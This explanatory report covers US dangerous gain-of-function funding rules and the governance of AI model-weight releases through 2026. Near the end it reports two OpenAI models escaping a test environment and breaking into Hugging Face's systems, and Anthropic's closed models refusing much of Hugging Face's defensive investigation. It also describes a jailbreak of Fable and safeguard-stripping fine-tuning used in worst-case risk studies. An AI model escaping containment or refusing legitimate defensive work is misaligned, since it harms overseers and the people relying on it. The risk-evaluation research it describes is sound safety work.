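The 2024 rules would require special review for more studies, but they were narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky research.

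Institutions had a year to prepare, until May 6, 2025. That January, NIH published its own instructions, which West and Bohn (2025) explained to university research administrators in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*. On May 5, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. Several experts called the order's wording vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

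### Seven outcomes instead of a list of pathogens

The White House approved the replacement on July 20, 2026 and released it on July 28. Its authors largely kept the order's wording, according to the *Science* article that Huxiu published in translation. Under the new policy, the U.S. Government will not fund research with a biological agent that could seriously harm society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

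- making the agent more harmful
- weakening a useful immune response or the protection from a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an extinct or eradicated agent

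The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all living things, but some scientists think a ban is premature.

A "biological agent" can be any microorganism, or component of one, capable of harming people, animals, plants, food, water or materials. The rules can therefore apply to a virus that officials haven't listed and don't know to infect people. This would have mattered for the bat viruses in Wuhan, which NIH did not refer for review partly because nobody had shown that they could infect people.

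However, the outcomes cover a lot of research that poses little danger. Changing a virus's host range counts even if the change makes the virus less able to infect humans. The policy relies on its other condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

The policy defines such consequences as substantial harm to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Information that could help someone cause harm can also count. But officials set no minimum probability, and "substantial" could cover anything from a bad season for one crop to a pandemic.

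The policy also leaves it unclear how much a project's benefits matter. It opens by stating that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the consequences test adds that reviewers should weigh the benefit of developing treatments and vaccines against the potential harm. If that benefit can take a project outside the definition, a funder could approve a dangerous experiment by judging it valuable enough. If it can't, the ban might cover the resistance studies that, as Gryphon found, regulators require before approving new antiviral drugs.

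### Which projects can still get funding?

After an independent review, funders may still support "potential DGOF" research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes and cause serious harm. Under P3CO, the HHS panel could approve the creation of a dangerous pathogen if it thought the benefits justified the risk. The new reviewers must instead make sure that a project will not become DGOF research, and applicants must change their experiments to prevent this. The two bird flu projects that the HHS panel found acceptable would probably fail this test, since both studied how bird flu becomes transmissible between mammals.

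GAO had complained that the old test for referring a project, "reasonably anticipated", was never defined. The 2026 policy says research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts need not be confident that it will happen, but they can disregard outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A program officer who saw a 30 percent chance that a project would create a pandemic virus would now have to flag it.

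The same officer would have more trouble deciding whether to refuse the proposal, because research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is ineligible for funding, but the policy does not define that phrase. One reviewer might call a 30 percent risk substantial and reject the proposal, while another might send it for review. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, called the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous.

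Researchers must report work that makes an agent more harmful, but the policy does not specify which strain they should compare the agent with. Scientists disagreed on this same question over Boston University's hybrid coronavirus.

### An independent panel that still gives advice

NIAID used to decide which of its own proposals the HHS panel would see, and HHS kept the panel's membership secret. The 2026 policy creates one independent third-party review body (ITPRB) for all federal funding agencies. To protect the body's independence, HHS plans to run it through a federally funded research and development center, a research organization that works for the government under a long-term arrangement. The body's members will include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement.

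The body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy does not expressly require the names to be published, but according to the *Science* article, the government will make the list public. Publication would let outsiders judge the body's expertise, but it could also expose members to threats like those HHS staff had already received over gain-of-function research. Officials still have to decide whether working for the government counts as a conflict, which HHS and its critics had disputed.

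The ITPRB should finish a review within 90 days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". It has 30 days for an expedited review. An agency can request one if the benefits exceed the risks and the project either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The policy sets no penalty for missing either deadline.

The body must publish a report on its recommendations each year, which HHS did not have to do under P3CO. These reports may not reveal much more about the body's reasoning, because the policy does not require them to give reasons for the recommendations. It also lets the body withhold confidential business information and anything that might compromise security.

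The ITPRB, rather than the funding agency, will now assess potential DGOF projects. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer grade their own work, according to Huxiu. But the ITPRB only makes a recommendation, and the policy does not expressly require the agency to follow it. An agency that ignored the recommendation would still risk exposure in the annual report.

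A later administration could also end the panel by withdrawing the policy. The *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill that Senator Rand Paul reported in September 2025, would create a review board by law.

### Signed statements, audits and penalties

Before applying for federal money, a researcher must attest in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency looks for projects that the researcher and institution missed. An institutional committee of at least five people without conflicts of interest helps assess anything the researcher flags. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents on this committee, a much weaker measure than the approval by local health authorities that Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted.

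Several people therefore have to miss or ignore a dangerous project for it to escape review. But the researcher, the institution and the funder may all want it to go ahead. The policy's main check on their judgment is a random audit by the ITPRB, which may examine up to 25 percent of negative attestations (statements that a project falls outside the rules) each year.

Even at the maximum audit rate, a false attestation would have a 75 percent chance of not being selected. With ten false attestations, auditors would have about a 94 percent chance of selecting at least one. The audit could therefore reveal a widespread problem but would be a poor way to catch a single dangerous project. The policy also sets no minimum rate, so the body could comply without auditing anything.

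The guidance will have to specify which attestations the ITPRB receives. Agencies must send it the attestations for "all potential DGOF research" proposals, which might mean only projects that somebody has already flagged. Auditors looking for missed projects would also need the attestations for unflagged projects.

If a project turns out to be DGOF research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. That is much faster than EcoHealth's reporting, but the requirement still depends on scientists recognizing the danger. The policy contains no measurable trigger like the growth limit in EcoHealth's grant.

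Researchers and institutions that break the rules may lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. HHS had already barred EcoHealth for five years under its existing powers, so the new policy mainly states the penalty in advance and lets agencies treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Agencies can also suspend or withhold support, which would have suited EcoHealth's late report better than ending the grant.

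Agencies must say in their award terms that compliance with the policy is material to the government's payments under the False Claims Act. That law lets the government sue people who obtain federal money by deception, so false statements may also be expensive.

Reviewers can also address publication before an experiment starts, which nobody did with the H5N1 papers. A project's risk plan can include limits on sharing information and a warning to journals before researchers submit a manuscript. Agencies cannot fund life-science research in countries of concern, and they must check that laboratories in other foreign countries meet American safety and security standards.

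### Private laboratories and computer models

If a university that receives federal life-science money finds DGOF research that another sponsor pays for, it must report the work to its main federal funder every year. But the policy only "strongly encourages" the university to develop procedures for stopping such work. Boston University could still have paid for its hybrid coronavirus itself. The university would have had to report the experiment if it met the DGOF definition, but the government might have learned of it only after the work was finished.

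Laboratories that take no federal money do not have to report anything. Officials warn that those without equivalent oversight may have trouble getting federal funding or contracts later, but this matters little to a company that wants neither. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all DGOF research would require legislation. An interagency group will consider how to manage the risks from private research.

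Computational work is also largely exempt. In 2022 NSABB discussed software that might find ways to make a pathogen spread faster, and the 2024 policy offered voluntary guidance on computational research. The 2026 policy instead has the White House science office convene a group to monitor developments in biology and AI, but gives the group no powers or reporting deadline.

A file can't infect anyone, which is a good reason to exempt the design of a pathogen on a computer, but publishing the design could help someone make the organism. A month before the policy's release, technology executives including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Such screening could stop some people from turning a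 dangerous design into an organism, no matter who produced the design.

### Will the policy stop the right research?

The U.S. Government argues that the old system was too complicated and left too much to individual judgment. In its summary, it promises "a single, clear standard" and says it does not want to impede basic research or the development of medical products. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) presents the ban as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The case for a ban is that some experiments could do so much harm that no plausible benefit would justify them, and that leaving each decision to a panel makes mistakes more likely.

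Lipsitch has long wanted tighter rules, but he doubts that this policy sets a clear standard. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that its effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under its text, an agency could use the footnote on benefits to fund dangerous work, or the broad definition of harm to refuse nearly any study that alters a pathogen.

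Gigi Gronvall, now at Johns Hopkins University, expects the second result. She told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also pointed out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict its outcome. That unpredictability is a serious objection to the penalties, which can apply to researchers who fail to recognize unexpected DGOF research as well as to those who hide it.

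ASM supports strong oversight but argues that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would reduce accidents but do less to prevent the misuse of published results.

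Nobody could yet measure how much research the new policy had deterred. But the critics' prediction is plausible, because the 2014 pause deterred researchers it did not cover, and the broad 2025 suspension used a definition much like the new one. Clear guidance with worked examples could prevent some of this deterrence.

### What was in force by December 2026?

The policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions, and departments 180 days to publish guidance for their own missions and authorities. The policy's deadlines run from its issue, which HHS dates to July 20, but the *Science* article counted 90 days from the public release and gave October 26 as the deadline for the ITPRB.

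| Task | Time allowed | Counting from July 20 | Counting from July 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the ITPRB | 90 days | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | November 17, 2026 | November 25, 2026 |
| Publish departmental guidance, change award terms and set up institutional committees | 180 days | January 16, 2027 | January 24, 2027 |

In late September, biosafety specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were still collecting comments on what the guidance should contain, according to the Pandora Report (2026). They wanted examples from people who would have to apply the rules.

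By early December the deadline for the ITPRB had passed, whichever way it was counted. HHS still promised more details of the body "at a later date" and had posted no reviews under the new policy. The ban on funding DGOF research remained in force, but there was no sign that the panel that was supposed to review potential DGOF projects had begun work.

The 2025 suspension was therefore probably still in force too, since NIH had made lifting it depend partly on the creation of the review body. The new policy had replaced the P3CO framework, so researchers with paused projects could not go back to the old HHS panel.

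## Who decides today whether model weights may be released?

In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release model weights. In December 2026, an American company could still publish a model's weights without asking any federal agency. By contrast, federal funding for dangerous virology experiments is now banned, and borderline work goes to an independent panel. The government did interfere with some AI releases that year and forced two models offline, but both were closed models that their developer could still switch off.

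### How OpenAI and Meta chose

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. It followed its own Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests. OpenAI's staff tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could through further training, and an internal advisory group concluded that it still fell short of the framework's "High" level. Outside experts commented on the methods, but OpenAI's leaders made the decision, under a framework that they had written and could change.

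Meta made the opposite choice in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights, after years of publishing those of its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in July 2025 that new safety concerns would require the company to be careful about what it open-sourced. Withholding weights also makes a model harder for competitors to copy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

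Both companies were judging their own products. NIAID had a similar conflict of interest when it decided which of its own proposals to refer to the HHS panel, but at least that panel existed. A developer chooses how much outside review to seek, if any.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

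Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

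The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Yet fear of such misuse is the closest link between AI and the research that HHS spent years trying to control.

Developers also can't see the criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model met the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. HHS was secretive about its panel's reasoning, but it published the panel's eight criteria.

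In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Concern about hacking had grown in April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at it. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power and directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

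According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, but this cooperation did not prevent the later ban.

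Officials gave a different reason for acting. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to postpone the release, but Anthropic had not agreed. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a plausible use for a pause, but Transformer objected that no formal test or agreed threshold supported the decision, and that officials had applied export law to a problem it was not designed for.

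On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a license to export the models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, *Fortune*, 2026).

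OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had requested this, and Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned a general launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The journals that held back the H5N1 papers in 2011 also complied with a request that had no legal force, but OpenAI, unlike the journals, had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models.

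The June directive worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If the company had published Fable's weights at launch, an order on June 12 would have come too late.

### The framework nobody outside may read

On August 4, White House officials showed the finished framework to AI companies. They did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

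Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that officials did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, a company would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a highly secure environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

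The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the exemption covers open models made by American companies. Ramkumar expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be most affected, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit anything.

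The exemption is backward from a safety perspective, because nobody can recall published weights, so an open release needs an early check more than a closed one does. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants people to build on American open models instead of Chinese ones. Officials may also have had little choice, because a developer that would rather publish at once gains nothing from a voluntary scheme.

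The exemption may not last. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open-weight models later.

Critics from both parties objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark but had none for hiding how the program works. Publishing the test questions could help a developer train a model to hide its abilities, but publishing who must submit a model, how long a review takes and who decides would not. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the document.

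In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework, saying that the government does not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed basic questions that no outsider could answer, including which models the framework covers.

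### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had already argued that the government was in effect licensing AI models. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But he objects that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, without any law from Congress that gives it this power. Since the government shut down Fable, companies have good reason to treat its next request as an order.

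Conner also fears that the administration could abuse secret rules by delaying one company's model while clearing a competitor's. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's work for the Defense Department. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

The administration describes the arrangement as voluntary cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country ahead in AI. Officials can point out that the order explicitly denies any licensing power, and companies can legally stay out of the framework.

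For the leading closed models, Conner has the better argument. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if officials later raised safety concerns. The evidence is still thin, because it comes mainly from one forced shutdown and one launch that OpenAI agreed to limit. An ordinary licensing system would give applicants more protection than Anthropic had, because they would know the standard and could appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

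None of this amounts to a licensing system for open weights. The developers whose releases would be hardest to correct face the least federal pressure to submit to a review.

### What Europe and China require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers open-weight models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. The Act exempts developers from those duties if they make a model's weights public under a free, open-source license, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

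A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models, but some are harder to meet after an open release because the developer can't see how people use their copies.

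The Act does not require a developer to get permission before publishing weights. The Commission can impose fines and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though withdrawal works only for closed models. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, according to Enterprise DNA.

China has been moving from encouraging open models toward controlling some of them. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which within a day ranked above Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech the next day but also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access. The most restrictive option was barring public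 release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

On October 16 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners using them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

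The exemption for published technology protects people who share weights that are already available. It does less for the developer of a new model, whose weights are not public until someone releases them. If officials treat posting restricted weights online as an export, the developer would seem to need a license first, even if a simplified one. Under the draft, China's could therefore become the only one of these systems in which officials can refuse an open release in advance. The Dutch government similarly claimed that Fouchier needed an export license before publishing his manuscript.

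| | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of open weights | Is permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary framework, unpublished | American open models reportedly exempt | No |
| European Union | AI Act in force | Lighter duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | No |
| China | Draft export controls, with advance registration for now | Published technology exempt; simplified licensing for open-source exports | Probably, for restricted models, if the draft takes effect |

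The American framework can't do much about Chinese models, since Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer for an NSA test. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), officials have also considered making American companies that host Chinese models accept liability for security breaches, or using trade restrictions to cut off access. These measures would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, and a criminal could still download the weights.

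### The July letter and Amodei's reply

Reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models started a public argument in July. On July 24, twenty-five companies and organizations published a letter defending open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft and Hugging Face signed, as did Meta, even though it had withheld Muse Spark's weights three months earlier. By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, according to Microsoft.

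The signatories argued that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without paying a few large providers for every task. They acknowledged that developers cannot control weights after release, but said that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more people can find and fix the flaws in an open model. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warned against "premature restrictions".

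Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website within days. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies. Instead, he wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. To work fully, the tests would have to be global, which would require China's cooperation.

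Amodei disputed the claim that wide access necessarily favors defenders. A capable model might help an attacker turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but making and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. He wanted to test whether open models were more dangerous instead of deciding in advance.

A security incident that month gives the letter's signatories some support. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then turned to an open-weight model from Z.ai, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts.

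This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. A closed developer could have given a vetted security team a version with fewer restrictions, though Hugging Face would have had to arrange that before the attack. The example is also weak evidence about biology. A software company can often patch a flaw within days, while people can't become immune to a new virus that quickly, so the signatories could be right about hacking while Amodei is right about pathogens.

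The main disagreement is over what to do before there is proof of harm. A rule that waits for "demonstrated harms" suits a product that its maker can recall, but developers cannot recall open weights. Mandatory testing, if slow or badly designed, could needlessly keep useful models from hospitals and researchers.

Each side also has money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei's exemption for less capable models partly addresses his accusation, since it would spare most small companies, though not one that wanted to release a leading open model. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and many other signatories build products on those models.

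In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and said that businesses in many industries benefited from their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In its July *BSA Letter to US Senate Commerce Committee on AI Legislative Priorities* (2026), however, the group had asked for narrow safeguards on frontier models that threaten national security.

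### What Congress might change

Members of Congress have proposed more oversight and more support for open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. A 2025 Senate bill would require the Energy Department to test the most powerful models and would fine developers who don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

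Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

The bill that deals most directly with releasing weights is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it as under deliberation. The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. It gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that requires an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model only through an app would therefore need a new assessment to publish the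 weights.

Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks and decide whether to release a model, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the largest developers. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The HHS panel had to weigh benefits against risks in a similar way, with no agreed method for doing so.

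Obernolte's definition of catastrophic risk also addresses marginal risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers could disregard information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company could therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's open weights, to show that its model added no danger.

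## Can a reviewer tell before release how dangerous a model's weights are?

Obernolte's bill would stop a developer from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's open weights. Developers already make that comparison. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, after rating its risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and loss of human control. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the rating means the model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

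The company compared Beam with twelve other open models on a test of routine molecular biology. Beam answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly, which placed it eighth of the thirteen but well above 33 percent, a score that already beats the median expert biologist. The test covers ordinary laboratory knowledge, so neither comparison shows whether Beam is dangerous. But the comparison with experts might make a reviewer want to know more, even though Beam's rank among the models gives little cause for worry.

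### More dangerous than what?

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. To find the expected harm, a reviewer multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its severity and adds up the results. The marginal risk therefore depends on what the reviewer thinks would happen if the developer withheld the weights.

Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and the chance of one in a given year is 0.10 percent if nobody can download a capable model, 0.18 percent with the open models already available, and 0.20 percent once a new model is released too. These figures are invented for illustration.

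| What the reviewer compares the release with | Expected deaths in the first year without it | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world with no capable open models | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| The open models already available | 1,800 | 2,000 | 200 |
| The same models, plus an equally capable one that a rival will publish in three months | 1,950 | 2,000 | 50 |

The first comparison includes harm from models that other developers have already released, so it measures the danger of open release in general. The other two are closer to what the reviewer has to decide. But the last one depends on a guess about a competitor, and a developer that wants to publish has an incentive to guess that the competitor will release soon. Two developers could each justify releasing their weights by predicting that the other is about to do the same.

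Judging each model against the last one also lets the total risk climb. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that raises expected harm by no more than 10 percent over the previous release. Ten models in a row that each added the full 10 percent would all pass without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything, and together they would raise expected harm to about 2.6 times its starting level.

A fixed baseline, such as the information people could find before the first capable open model, would show the increase. Gryphon used a similar baseline when it compared modified viruses with natural strains, which don't become more dangerous when a laboratory publishes a paper. But a reviewer who used only a fixed baseline would eventually refuse models that added almost nothing to what people could already download, and those refusals would protect very few people. A reviewer needs the current baseline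 to judge what one release will change, and the fixed one to see how much risk has built up.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A reviewer also has to decide which version of a model to test, because an attacker can remove an open model's safeguards. Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests. That figure is useful to a business that runs Beam unaltered, but a reviewer can learn little from it about what a determined attacker could do.

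OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss's weights could be before it released them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure computing budget but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

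On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. A reviewer who tested only the released version would have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one of the others scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as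 o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

The extra training helped less with hacking. The altered model still scored below o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network without hints.

OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" level of danger, so it was reasonable to infer that a weaker model was too. But o3 is an awkward baseline for an open release because OpenAI can watch for misuse of o3 and cut off a user, which it can't do with gpt-oss.

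Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond other open models, because they did not give those models the same extra training. They may also have understated the danger, because they had limited training data and simple tools, and most of their tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. An attacker with better tools might get more out of the same weights. They concluded that the marginal risk was small, but cautioned that a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without a clear jump at any single release. Fifteen months later, Reflection AI included gpt-oss among the twelve models in its baseline.

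### Can a developer leave the danger out?

An attacker can more easily restore an ability that a model was trained to hide than teach it one it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether developers could take advantage of this. They trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they first removed the roughly 8 to 9 percent of training documents that software flagged as related to dangerous biology.

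The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, but about as well on unrelated subjects. The filtering also held up against as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (word fragments). Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood a combination of attacks. They acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment and skill to run a hundred, and they think collecting good training material may be harder for an attacker. Their models were also much smaller and less capable than the leading open models, so the result may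 not hold for those.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version of this approach. When it trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The two findings are compatible, since a model can learn a lot from half the material on a subject. A reviewer should give a developer credit for filtering only after testing how much knowledge the model retains and how easily someone can restore the rest.

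Filtering training data matters even more for models that work directly with DNA, because they can't refuse requests as a chatbot can. One such model, Evo 2, can predict the effects of mutations and generate genetic sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on data from some of those viruses, which gave it a modest ability to make predictions about one of them, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

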